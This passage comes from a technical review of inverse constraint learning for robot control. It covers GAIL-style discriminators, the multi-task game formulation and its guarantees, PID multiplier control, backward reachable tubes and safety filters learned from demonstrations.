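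The benchmark's MECL also differs from the original, although both use x = −3 as the threshold. All of its networks have three hidden layers of 64 units. For HalfCheetah, a constraint network of that size with all 24 state and action inputs has about 10,000 weights, compared with 521 in the original, so it can more easily overfit a small set of demonstrations. The benchmark also uses new experts and adds a bonus for staying balanced to Ant's reward, so its reward totals are not comparable with those from 2021.

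Tuning affects the other methods as well. For their 2026 experiments with VICRL, Papadopoulos and Vouros list at least nine sets of hyperparameters, and the constraint network's learning rate varies by a factor of ten across them.

The choice of violation measure can also make the same behaviour look better or worse. Anwar and colleagues plotted the average number of violations per time step, while the benchmark uses the percentage of episodes with at least one violation. If 40 percent of HalfCheetah's episodes contained a single forbidden step, the benchmark's violation rate would be 40 percent, but the average per time step would be 0.0004, which would look like zero on a graph. The reward measures are more similar because both count reward only up to the first violation, where Anwar and colleagues ended the episode.

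The two re-tests are not independent, because Liu, Gaurav, Rezaee and Poupart worked on both papers, and each paper proposes a competing method. The separate team that repeated the transfer experiments in 2023 also had a competing method, but found that constraints learned from Ant with the 2021 method worked well for the Point robot, whose constraint network in the original experiment received only x and y. This suggests that Gaurav and colleagues' settings explain the failure on Ant better than a basic inability to learn a boundary from Ant's position does. But the transfer experiments did not measure where the learned boundary was. Running the original code with its original settings, and reporting the constraint error alongside the policy's scores, would address both the cause of the failure and the location of the boundary.

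## 2023: Constraint learning as adversarial imitation

Both baselines from 2021 train the constraint network as an ordinary classifier, yet the GAIL variant matched the expert in training, and the binary classifier later achieved higher reward than MECL on three of five benchmark robots. Classification therefore seems to account for much of constraint learning's performance. A new formulation in 2023 made classification central and added a guarantee on the resulting policy.

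### The discriminator as a constraint network

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which trains a policy to behave so much like an expert that a classifier, called the discriminator, can't distinguish the two. The algorithm runs the policy, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, updates the policy using the discriminator's new scores, and repeats. On the harder simulated robots, the policy almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance. It matched the expert on a humanoid, where behaviour cloning never got above 60 percent.

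Ho and Ermon's discriminator is high on the policy's data, so one minus its output plays the part of ζ. In that notation, the discriminator maximizes

E_expert[log ζ(s,a)] + E_policy[log(1 − ζ(s,a))],

which is the usual cross-entropy objective for a classifier. The policy's reward is −log(1 − ζ), a bonus for resembling the expert that is about 4.6 at ζ = 0.99 and 0.01 at ζ = 0.01. The constraint-learning variant adds log ζ to the known reward instead. That term is about −0.01 at ζ = 0.99 and −4.6 at ζ = 0.01, so it works as a penalty and leaves the known reward nearly unchanged wherever the network allows an action.

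On the expert's data, cross-entropy and the 2021 likelihood have the same gradient, ∇log ζ. They differ on the policy's data, where the likelihood contributes −∇log ζ and cross-entropy contributes

∇log(1 − ζ) = −[ζ/(1 − ζ)] ∇log ζ.

The table gives the size of the downward push on a pair the policy visits, first as a weight on ∇log ζ and then as its effect on the input to the network's final sigmoid.

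| ζ | Likelihood: weight | Cross-entropy: weight | Likelihood: effect on input | Cross-entropy: effect on input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Cross-entropy quickly corrects a forbidden pair that the network has wrongly allowed, and eases off once ζ is low. The likelihood does the reverse.

The two losses also settle in different places. Suppose the expert visits a pair with frequency e and the policy with frequency p, and the policy stays fixed. Under the likelihood, the net push on the sigmoid's input is (e − p)(1 − ζ), which has the same sign at every ζ. The output therefore heads for 1 or 0 until a regularizer or a change in the policy stops it. Under cross-entropy, the net push is e(1 − ζ) − pζ, which is zero at

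ζ = e / (e + p).

*Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) gives this formula for GAIL's ideal discriminator, and *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) derives it the same way, by maximizing the objective separately at each point. If the policy visits a harmless pair twice as often as the expert does, cross-entropy pushes the network's output for that pair to one third, while the unregularized likelihood pushes it to zero. If only the policy visits a pair, both losses push the output to zero, so cross-entropy does not prevent the network from forbidding a safe route that the expert never took.

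### What remains when the policy matches the expert

Once the policy visits every pair as often as the expert does, e equals p and the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) conclude in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reusable reward. The discriminator has the same problem when used as a constraint network, because an output of 0.5 everywhere does not distinguish any pair from another.

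The known reward changes this somewhat. In the two-bridge example, the lower bridge earns 10 and the upper bridge 9. When the policy has learned to take the upper bridge, ζ there is 0.5. If ζ were also 0.5 on the lower bridge, the penalties would be equal and the policy would return to the lower bridge for its higher reward. The policy stays away only if ζ on the lower bridge is below 0.5/e, or about 0.18. Neither the expert nor the policy now visits that bridge, so no data constrain ζ there. As the network's shared weights change, ζ can rise above 0.18 on the lower bridge, and the policy then returns to it.

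Training therefore guarantees only that the penalty is large enough for the original task, and it may be too small for a new one. This kind of forgetting makes a constraint too lenient, which could explain why the GAIL variant's constraint allowed many violations in the 2023 transfer experiment. It cannot explain the 2021 transfer results, in which the same baseline's constraint was too strict.

Fu and colleagues keep the information by changing the form of the discriminator to

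D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / [exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)],

where f is a learned function and the learner fills in π(a|s) from the current policy. When D is 0.5, f equals log π(a|s), so f still distinguishes good actions from bad ones after D has become uninformative. With a further restriction that separates the reward from the effects of the dynamics, their method imitated about as well as GAIL and did far better when the environment changed.

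A constraint learner could use a whole-trajectory version of this discriminator, with f(τ) = βr(τ) + log ζ(τ) plus a learned constant. When D = 0.5, the discriminator's gradient with respect to the constraint network is half the likelihood gradient. The policy's distribution is then proportional to exp(βr(τ)) ζ(τ), as the 2021 derivation requires.

### A reward that gives the exact distribution

The 2021 policy step only approximates that distribution, because it subtracts λ(1 − ζ) from the reward. An exact policy step drops λ and trains on

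r(s,a) + (1/β) log ζ(s,a),

with an entropy bonus of weight 1/β. By the lemma that Anwar and colleagues use to justify their own policy step, the best policy under this objective gives each trajectory a probability proportional to

exp(β [r(τ) + (1/β) log ζ(τ)]) = exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ),

which is exactly P_θ.

In the three-route world, the half-trained network assigns ζ values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 to the fast, middle and slow routes. With β = 1, their penalized rewards are −0.30, 0.90 and −0.69, and the optimal policy takes them with probabilities 0.200, 0.664 and 0.136. Computing the gradient requires these probabilities, which no value of λ could produce.

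The result holds for deterministic environments with undiscounted penalties and a finite β. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 would count for less than 1 percent of its undiscounted penalty. In the 2021 settings the entropy weight 1/β is zero, which would remove the penalty for any ζ above zero. The GAIL variant keeps the full log ζ but trains ζ with cross-entropy, so none of the 2021 experiments combined the likelihood gradient with the policy step it requires.

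### Constraint learning as a game

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, by Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), starts from a class F of possible cost functions. It looks for the highest-reward policy whose cost is no higher than the expert's under every function in F. The policy may be safer than the expert, whereas imitation learning would require their costs to be equal. The method does not use the maximum entropy model.

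Written with a Lagrange multiplier, this becomes a game in which c and λ maximize, and π minimizes,

[J(π_E) − λ J_c(π_E)] − [J(π) − λ J_c(π)].

The cost function and the multiplier appear only as the product λc, which later work uses to merge them. The single-task algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Policy step: find the policy πᵢ with the highest reward whose cost under the current cᵢ is at most the expert's, J_cᵢ(π_E).
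2. Constraint step: choose the next c in F to maximize the total excess cost of all policies so far over the expert's, minus a regularizer.

In the three-route world, suppose each route's cost starts at 0 and can rise to 1, and the regularizer slightly favours low costs. The first policy takes the fast route, so the constraint step raises that route's cost and leaves the others at 0. The budget is the expert's own cost, which is 0, so the second policy has to avoid the fast route and takes the middle one, as the expert does. The slow route is still allowed. Gaurav and colleagues' method had to assign a cost to the harmless middle route to get the same behaviour, because its fixed budget of 0.5 left a spare allowance that the policy could use up.

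### The guarantee

Theorem 3.1 in the paper concerns regret, which is how much better the constraint step would have scored over all rounds with the single best fixed cost function ĉ. Let Gᵢ(c) be the excess cost of policy πᵢ over the expert under c, let T be the number of steps in an episode, and let ε̄ be the average regret per round, divided by T. According to the theorem, at least one round produces a cost function whose optimal policy satisfies

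J(πᵢ) ≥ J(π_E) and Gᵢ(c*) ≤ ε̄T,

where c* is the true cost function. That policy earns at least as much as the expert and is nearly as safe.

The reward half is short. The expert always meets a budget equal to its own cost, so it is among the policies that each policy step considers, and the best of them earns at least as much. For safety, the definition of regret gives

average of [Gᵢ(ĉ) − Gᵢ(cᵢ)] = ε̄T.

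Each policy respects its budget, so Gᵢ(cᵢ) is never positive, and the average of Gᵢ(ĉ) is at most ε̄T. The true cost function belongs to F and cannot score better in hindsight than ĉ, so the average of Gᵢ(c*) is at most ε̄T too. At least one round must be at or below the average. (The last line of the printed proof has the sign of the excess cost reversed, but the line before it gives the result.)

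The proof does not show which round is the good one. The algorithm returns the constraint that does best on validation data, but the learner cannot measure c* directly. Picking one of the πᵢ at random for each episode avoids having to choose a round, since both bounds also hold for the average. However, this does not produce a single constraint to reuse.

A "no-regret" update is one whose average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. For the related problem of learning rewards, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes total regret that grows as √N over N rounds, so the error shrinks as 1/√N. If ε̄ were exactly 1/√N, twenty rounds would guarantee an excess cost of at most 224 in a 1,000-step episode with costs between −1 and 1. Guaranteeing at most 10 would take 10,000 rounds. Kim and colleagues used ten or twenty, so any good results come from the problems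 being easier than the worst case.

The theorem also assumes that F is convex and compact and contains the true cost function, that every policy step finds the optimum, and that the learner knows the expert's expected costs exactly. "Convex" means that the average of any two functions in F is also in F. Linear functions with bounded weights satisfy this, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not. The theorem doesn't require the expert to be maximum entropy, or even optimal. If the expert violates the true constraint, the policy may violate it about as much.

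### From the game back to a classifier

In practice the constraint step again trains a classifier, as Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. Kim and colleagues label the policy's data 1 and the expert's −1, and fit a cost between 0 and 1 by squared error. With visit frequencies p and e as before, the ideal cost is

c = max(0, (p − e)/(p + e)).

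The cost is 0 where the policy matches the expert, whereas cross-entropy would leave both ζ and the cost at 0.5. If p counts the visits of all earlier policies, as specified in the algorithm, a pair that only an early policy visited keeps a cost of 1. The lower bridge would therefore stay forbidden after the policy stopped using it. Keeping old data would help a cross-entropy discriminator in the same way.

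The policy step needed several additions that are not in the theory. Each round starts by cloning the expert's behaviour, which reduces the amount of simulation needed. The policy also receives the current value of the constraint function as an input, which Kim and colleagues found crucial. Early in training, the expert's cost under a poor constraint can be so low that the policy learns nothing, so they add a buffer to the budget and shrink it to zero over the rounds. While the buffer is positive, Gᵢ(cᵢ) can be positive too, and the proof does not apply.

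### PID control of the multiplier

The usual update for λ overshoots because it adds up past violations, which makes it a form of integral control. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), adds a proportional and a derivative term, which gives the method its name:

Δ = J_c − α,

I ← max(0, I + Δ),

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_c − previous J_c)).

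The proportional term reacts to the current excess and shrinks as cost falls. The derivative term raises λ when cost is increasing, even if cost is still under budget, and ignores decreases. Setting K_P and K_D to zero leaves the usual integral-only rule. Kim and colleagues use K_P = 0.05, K_I = 0.0005 and K_D = 0.1. The next table compares those values with an integral-only rule at K_I = 0.05, for a budget of 20 and a cost that had been steady at 60.

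| Cost | Excess Δ | λ, integral only | λ, PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| 40 | 20 | 3.00 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 10 | 3.50 | 1.54 |

In the third row, the integral-only rule still applies its full penalty, which would make the policy too cautious. The PID rule has almost no penalty left, so cost may rise again, in which case most of the response comes from the derivative term. A small integral term is necessary because, when the reward keeps pushing the policy to violate the constraint, the penalty must stay on even when the excess is zero, and the proportional and derivative terms can't provide that.

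In tests on four Safety Gym tasks, Stooke and colleagues found that proportional control reduced violations over a wide range of K_I. A large K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but it made λ swing between extremes and lowered the reward. *Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. Kim and colleagues chose PID control because it is relatively simple and did not test how much it contributed to their results.

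### Single-task tests on Ant

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on an Ant that earns reward for moving in the positive x direction. In one task, its speed may not exceed 0.75. In the other, it must stay on or above a sloping line, where 0.5x − y ≤ 0, so it can't run straight along the x-axis. The experts were policies trained with the true constraint, and each supplied 20 trajectories. The learned constraint was a linear function of speed alone in the first task and of position alone in the second, so the algorithm mainly had to find one number, the speed limit or the slope.

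The boundary is easier to locate in these tasks than in the 2021 robot tasks, where HalfCheetah's expert ran away from the forbidden region. Here the reward drives the expert towards the limit, so the demonstrations show where it lies. The table gives averages over three seeds, with reward and cost relative to the expert's.

| Task and method | Error in the learned limit | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
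| Speed, round 1 | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed, round 10 | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed, one-shot baseline | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |
| Position, round 1 | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position, round 10 | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position, one-shot baseline | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |

By round 10 the learned limits were almost exact, and both policies received more reward than their experts. The position policy also had a lower cost than its expert, while the speed policy had a slightly higher cost than its expert, which the theorem allows. The plotted cost totals appear to go below zero, so safe steps can offset unsafe ones and a low total does not rule out individual violations.

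The baseline adapts a method by Chou, Berenson and Ozay that collects trajectories with more reward than the demonstrations and fits the constraint once. The original method samples these trajectories uniformly, which is infeasible for a robot with about 30 state dimensions and 1,000-step trajectories, so Kim and colleagues collected them with reinforcement learning instead. Since the baseline fits the constraint the same way as their own method, its large errors are evidence that repeatedly retraining the policy and refitting the constraint helps, but weaker evidence about how well the original method works.

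Kim and colleagues then made the experts worse by adding random noise to every action, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in the speed task and 0.5 in the position task. The algorithm no longer recovered the limits exactly, but its policies still earned more than the noisy experts and were just as safe. The theorem predicts this outcome because it compares the policy with the expert's actual reward and cost and guarantees nothing about the constraint itself. Demonstrations of a single task were not enough to recover a more complex constraint, a maze of walls, and the researchers extended the game to several tasks that share one constraint.

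## 2023–2026: What demonstrations can identify, and why learned constraints forbid too much

When Kim and colleagues trained on noisy experts, their method learned slightly wrong constraints but still produced safe policies. Finding a safe policy for the demonstrated task is therefore easier than recovering the true constraint. Reusing a learned constraint is a third problem, because with a new reward it has to be correct wherever that reward leads the agent, and on a new robot it also has to suit a body that may turn or stop more slowly. Work since 2023 has examined how far demonstrations can meet each of these requirements.

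### Why the network forbids what the expert left out

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* traces over-conservative constraints to the entropy bonus, which gives a sufficiently flexible policy at least a small probability of visiting every state it can reach. The expert visits only some of those states. The constraint step improves its objective by raising the cost of states that the policy visits and the expert doesn't, so it tends to forbid them all.

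Kim and colleagues' squared-error classifier ideally gives a cost of 1 to any state that the policy visits and the expert never does, however rarely the policy goes there. In practice, a finite sample may miss the rare visits, and a small network may smooth them away. How much a learned constraint forbids unnecessarily therefore depends partly on the details of training.

The extra prohibitions are harmless on the original task but become a problem when the reward changes. A kitchen robot that learned only from demonstrations of making toast might treat the sink as forbidden and be unable to wash the dishes.

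### When the true constraint can be recovered

Kim and colleagues give a geometric condition for recovering the true cost function c*. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure ρ, the share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair. A policy's expected cost is then proportional to the sum of ρ(s,a) c(s,a) over all pairs. Because this sum is linear in ρ, the cost limit defines a hyperplane that separates safe policies from unsafe ones.

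Two points determine a line, and d points determine a plane in d dimensions. Lemma 3.2 in the paper therefore requires as many expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Each expert must be optimal for its own reward, and the constraint must limit the reward it earns. An expert that would not benefit from the forbidden behaviour lies away from the plane and gives no information about its position. No expert may be a mixture of the others. According to the lemma, c* is then, up to scaling, the only nonzero cost function under which all the experts have equal cost. A 7-by-7 grid with four moves has 196 state-action pairs, so it would need 196 such experts.

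As stated, the lemma claims too much. Every occupancy measure adds up to 1, so a cost function that charges the same amount everywhere also gives all the experts equal cost. In the discounted setting, the same is true of any cost of the form

η(s) − γ E[η(s′)],

where η is any function of the state. Its discounted total depends only on where the episode starts, so it is the same for every policy. The experts can at best determine which policies are safe in their own environment, while the costs of individual state-action pairs remain ambiguous.

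The lemma also cannot apply to hard constraints, because it requires experts to use every available state-action pair at least occasionally, and an expert who obeys a hard constraint never uses a forbidden pair. Kim and colleagues call the conditions quite strong and consider full recovery too ambitious.

Potential shaping terms, which have the form η(s) − γE[η(s′)], also limit what a learner can find out about rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse problem, in which the constraints are known and the learner infers the reward. They show that an expert's behaviour reveals less about the reward when a constraint is active. In one example, an expert with an entropy bonus of weight 1 chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. The expert would normally take the better action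 88 percent of the time, but a constraint caps its share at 75 percent. If there were no cap, a 75 percent share would imply a reward difference of log 3, or about 1.10, but under the cap any difference of 1.10 or more fits the same behaviour.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under their assumptions, a learned reward works for all slightly different dynamics and all cost limits only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. Potential shaping does not change the best policy in the original environment, but it depends on the transition probabilities, so it can change the best policy when those change. Restricting the rewards that the learner may consider can remove the ambiguity. On a grid of 36 cells with two known constraints, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned rewards from the expert's exact behaviour and then removed the constraints. When only the 20 cells on the edge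 could have a reward, the loss compared with the true optimum was practically zero. When every cell could have one, the loss was 0.0017. Learners that ignored the constraints during training lost 0.29 and 0.59.

Their analysis also applies to constraint learning, because an entropy-seeking expert with a soft constraint acts as if it were maximizing r − λc plus entropy. If the learner knew β and the exact probability of every action, it could recover r − λc up to potential shaping, then subtract the known reward to obtain λc. A single expert would then be enough, because exact action probabilities contain much more information than the best policy alone. Real demonstrations rarely provide those probabilities, especially for actions the expert seldom takes. Even with them, the remaining potential shaping means that the learned cost function might not work under new dynamics.

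### Learning from many tasks

Kim and colleagues next prove a weaker guarantee that does not require recovering c*. They assume that tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and share dynamics and a constraint, but that each has its own known reward. The multi-task algorithm trains one policy per task under the current cost function, then refits the cost function to the combined data from all the experts and policies. It considers only cost functions under which every demonstrating expert has a total cost of at most zero, so a new task, which has no expert to set its budget, can use a budget of zero.

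With enough tasks, there is a high probability that at least one round produces a cost function whose policies satisfy, on average over new tasks,

excess true cost over the expert ≤ ε̄T + 3εT,

loss of reward compared with the expert ≤ 2εT.

As in the single-task game, ε̄ is the average regret divided by the number of steps T. The other error, ε, comes from seeing only a sample of tasks. By the formula in the proof, choosing among 1,000 candidate cost functions with ε = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence requires about 2,100 tasks. Even then, the second term allows an excess cost of 300 in a 1,000-step episode. The guarantee covers only the average over tasks of the same kind, so a rare task could still go badly.

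In each of the experiment's ten tasks, a simulated Ant had to cross a maze from the top-left or bottom-left corner to one of ten cells in the rightmost column. The Ant could walk through walls at a true cost of 1 per step, and the learner had no information about their locations. A network trained on one task marked false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. A network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze. The policies matched the experts' reward and violations after a single round.

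Kim and colleagues also trained ten separate networks and combined their outputs by taking the average or the highest cost, but neither method worked. Each network assigns a high cost to cells its own expert did not use, so a safe cell that only one expert in ten uses can have an average cost of 0.9. When a single network trains on the combined data, that expert's visits directly offset the policies' visits to the same cell. Taking the lowest of the ten costs would allow any cell that at least one expert used and might have worked better, but the paper does not report a test of this.

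The maze was a simpler problem than the Ant's many joints suggest, because a planner chose the route on a 10-by-10 grid and ready-made controllers walked the Ant in one of four directions. The scores come from the ten training tasks. The experiment did not test the constraint on a new goal, though the recovered map suggests it would work for one.

### Staying within demonstrated behaviour

Knowing the reward for every task is often unrealistic, since two drivers may obey the same rules but prefer different routes and speeds. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) do without rewards by constructing a set of policies that are certain to be safe. They describe each policy by its expected discounted totals of features such as time spent speeding, and assume that every unknown cost is a weighted sum of those features.

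If two policies are within the cost limits, then so is any policy whose totals are halfway between theirs, because its expected costs are halfway between too. The same is true of every weighted average of the demonstrations, so any policy in their convex hull, the set of all these averages, is safe. The method converts the flat sides of the hull into cost limits, and a standard constrained algorithm then finds the best policy for a new reward within them. The method works even if the demonstrators aren't optimal, as long as they are safe.

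No larger set is certain to be safe, because for any policy outside the hull, some combination of rewards and costs would explain the demonstrations and make that policy unsafe. But the hull can be very restrictive. Suppose one driver speeds for two minutes but never tailgates, and another tailgates for two minutes but never speeds. The hull includes a policy that does one minute of each but excludes a policy that does neither, because the method cannot infer from the demonstrations that less speeding is safer.

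Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures of earlier behaviour may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues prove that this loss disappears as demonstrations accumulate, if the demonstrators are optimal or nearly optimal and the new rewards come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards. But the number of corners the demonstrations must reveal can grow exponentially with the number of features.

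Lindner and colleagues tested the method on 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often the agent could visit certain cells. The method stayed safe, and its reward approached the best safe reward as demonstrations were added. Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning were unsafe, including one that was given the true rewards and learned a shared penalty. In a driving simulator, the method learned from left and right turns at a junction and was then tested on driving straight. In another test, it learned among cautious drivers and then drove among aggressive ones. It remained safe in both tests but needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. When the optimizer found no policy inside the hull, a default controller stopped the car before the junction, which is safe but earns no reward.

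The safety guarantee still holds when the dynamics change because the limits apply to feature totals. If the true costs depend only on those features, the limits are as valid for a lorry as for a small car. However, the designer has to choose suitable features in advance, which is part of what a constraint network is supposed to learn.

### Forbidding states from which failure is unavoidable

A network that learns directly from states may include the robot's own limitations in the constraint. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 10 metres per second. With brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10 metres to stop. At 9 metres from the wall, it has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. Control engineers call the crash states the failure set. They call the larger set, which also includes every state from which failure is unavoidable, the backward reachable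 tube. With brakes that slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, the tube at this speed extends 25 metres from the wall.

Qadri and colleagues prove that an expert told to avoid the failure set has the same optimal policies as one told to avoid the tube, since entering the tube leads to failure. Demonstrations from such an expert therefore cannot identify which set is the true constraint. Qadri and colleagues also prove that an ideal learner infers the tube. In their theorem, the learner's first policy has an entropy bonus and no constraint, so it visits every state. The expert also has an entropy bonus, so it visits every state outside the tube. The best classifier then assigns each state a cost of log(p/e), where p and e are the policy's and the expert's visit frequencies. This cost is infinite exactly in the tube, where the expert never goes.

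This is the over-conservative solution under the best possible conditions. The learner still forbids every state the expert did not visit, but if the expert visits every state it safely can, the only states left are those in the tube. With ordinary demonstrations, the learner would also tend to forbid safe states that the expert did not visit. Demonstrations of many tasks reduce this excess, but no number of them would shrink the learned constraint from the tube to the failure set.

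Qadri and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle while a disturbance pushed it around. The car rolled forward at a speed of 0.6. A version that could change its speed by up to 1.5 could back away from the obstacle at 0.9, faster than the disturbance could push it. A version limited to changes of 0.7 could back away at only 0.1, and its tube was clearly larger. Kim and colleagues' multi-task algorithm, trained on about 200 tasks, learned regions that looked similar to the tubes computed by a conventional solver. The evidence is mainly visual. The text presents the accuracy scores as support for the tube, but the caption of their plot describes a comparison with the failure set.

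### Transfer between robots, including the 2021 tests

Whether a tube works for another robot depends on which robot is more agile. If the tube were learned from demonstrations by the car with weak brakes, the car with strong brakes would have to stay 25 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, although it needs only 10 metres.

This problem does not arise when a constraint learned from a more agile robot is applied to a less agile one, provided the two differ only in the range of their controls. Any manoeuvre that keeps the weaker robot safe is also available to the stronger one, so a weaker robot that can stay safe is never inside the stronger robot's tube. The learned constraint therefore removes none of the weaker robot's safe options. The car with weak brakes, for example, has to keep 25 metres away under the stronger car's constraint, exactly as it would under the true one. Qadri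 and colleagues show this for a demonstrator so agile that its tube is no larger than the failure set, but they expect an overly cautious policy when the demonstrator is only moderately agile. That cannot happen with their robots, which differ only in control range.

At 10 metres per second, though, the constraint's cost begins 10 metres from the wall, which is too late for the weaker car to stop. A policy trained over whole episodes can learn to brake earlier, but a controller that only checks whether the next state is forbidden would crash.

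Anwar and colleagues argued in 2021 that learned constraints can transfer because many constraints apply to every agent in an environment. That argument holds for a failure set such as the region beyond x = −3, but the network may have learned Ant's tube instead, and their experiments could hardly have revealed the difference. A walking robot can probably stop or turn within a short distance, so Ant's tube would extend little beyond the forbidden region. In the transfer to Point, the network received only x and y, so it could not represent a limit that depends on speed. The transfer to an Ant with two disabled legs went in the favourable direction, because the healthy Ant that supplied the demonstrations was more agile.

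In an earlier experiment, the network learned from HalfCheetah also forbade a margin in front of a wall. This margin could be part of a tube, but a lack of demonstrations near the wall would explain it just as well. The 2021 results therefore support reusing limits on location among robots that can stop quickly, but not reusing a constraint learned from a heavy, fast vehicle on a nimble one.

Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each robot's demonstrations, and forbidding only what all the constraints forbid. If the tubes are nested, their intersection is the tube of the most agile robot, so the method recovers the failure set only if that robot can avoid failure almost instantly. The method would also remove false prohibitions in states that at least one expert had visited.

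### Using the tube as a safety filter

The tube can be more useful than the failure set for the robot that supplied the demonstrations, because it identifies danger while the robot can still act. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses a learned constraint to build a safety filter, which corrects another controller's commands when they would lead to danger.

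The filter relies on a control barrier function B(x), which is zero or positive in a region where the robot can always remain. In every such state x, the robot must have a control that satisfies

dB/dt + κB ≥ 0,

where κ is a positive constant. As B approaches zero, this inequality permits it to fall only more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative. At each moment, the filter picks the control closest to the original command that meets the condition. To train B as a neural network, one needs examples of safe and unsafe states, and the unsafe ones must include states that are already doomed. Yang and Sibai generate new trajectories with the unfiltered controller and let the learned constraint label them.

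They compared the resulting filters with filters trained on true labels. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, then the percentage that reached the goal.

| Task | Labels from the learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that can move in any direction | 0; 80.6 | 0; 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2; 99.8 | 0.6; 99.4 |
| Car with a limited turning rate | 1.8; 97.6 | 0.3; 99.6 |
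| Quadrotor | 17.1; 77.2 | 1.5; 98.0 |

Yang and Sibai's description of the two kinds of filter as comparable is fair for the first three tasks but not for the quadrotor. Part of the quadrotor gap comes from a shortcut that saves training time by searching a coarse grid of controls until the last round. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor's collision rate was 9.3 percent, still about six times the rate with true labels.

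The results also depend heavily on the cost threshold above which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai set this threshold separately for each task, between 0.3 and 0.6. In the first task, the demonstrations stayed near the obstacle, and the learned constraint also marked areas farther away as unsafe. A filter trained on those labels could steer a robot away from safe areas.

### Choosing more informative demonstrations

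A demonstration shows where a constraint boundary lies only if the expert's path reaches it. If the start and goal are chosen at random, the shortest path often misses the obstacle. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) therefore let the learner choose each demonstration's start and goal.

Their method models the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, which estimates a function's value at every point and the uncertainty of that estimate. The learner draws several plausible constraints from this model and finds the most uncertain point on the boundary of each. For each point, it then looks for a start and a goal whose shortest safe path would touch the obstacle there. A demonstration from that start to that goal shows whether the obstacle is there, and the learner updates its model.

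On three tasks with a simple wheeled robot, the method classified 99.96, 100 and 99.56 percent of sampled points correctly, compared with 97.88, 99.12 and 94.92 percent when starts and goals were random. For a simulated quadcopter, the error fell from 5.8 to 0.8 percent. Most of the errors it avoided were near the boundary, where a small mistake can cause a collision. Qiu and colleagues also report fewer errors on a real robot arm, but give no accuracy figure.

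These gains require more knowledge than a neural constraint learner usually has. The method assumes known dynamics and an expert who takes a locally shortest path. The expert must also provide demonstrations on request, which may sometimes be impossible. The learner accepts some starting points with only a 30 percent chance of being safe under its model, so a requested demonstration may begin inside the obstacle.

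A learner can also choose where to explore. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define a set of feasible constraints and offer two exploration algorithms with bounds on the number of samples. One reduces a bound on the error in the estimated costs, and the other restricts the exploration policy. If the demonstrations are fixed, exploration can only improve the learner's knowledge of the environment, and cannot show whether the expert would have visited a state missing from the demonstrations under a different reward.

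*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* instead uses demonstrations from experts with different preferences. Its algorithm receives unlabelled trajectories and alternates between estimating which type of expert produced each one and updating each type's preferences. It adds forbidden states greedily, as Scobee and Sastry's algorithm does. The test used a 6-by-6 grid where water was forbidden, with ten demonstrations from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. The algorithm correctly forbade the water, but it also forbade several ordinary tiles that neither expert had visited.

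The two experts had different preferences, but both walked from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, so together they still left much of the grid unvisited. The experts in the AntMaze experiment had different destinations, which took them through more of the maze. Learning the rewards along with the constraint also makes the demonstrations ambiguous. The algorithm can assign a preference to water, as one of the terrain types, so a strong dislike of water would explain these demonstrations as well as a prohibition does.

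## 2024–2026: Whether the constrained policy step is needed

Much of the trouble with the 2021 method comes from the multiplier λ. It can overshoot, its learning rate has to suit the scale of the reward, and with a budget of zero it never decreases. In 2024, Hugessen and colleagues argued that a constraint learner can drop the multiplier and the budget and train an ordinary policy on reward minus a learned cost, as long as the network can make the cost as large as necessary. Constraint learning then becomes a form of inverse reinforcement learning. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* had identified the constrained inner loop as the difference between the two problems.

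### Absorbing the multiplier into the cost

The proof starts from the three-player game, in which c and λ maximize and the policy minimizes. Write G(c, λ) for the value of the game once the policy has responded:

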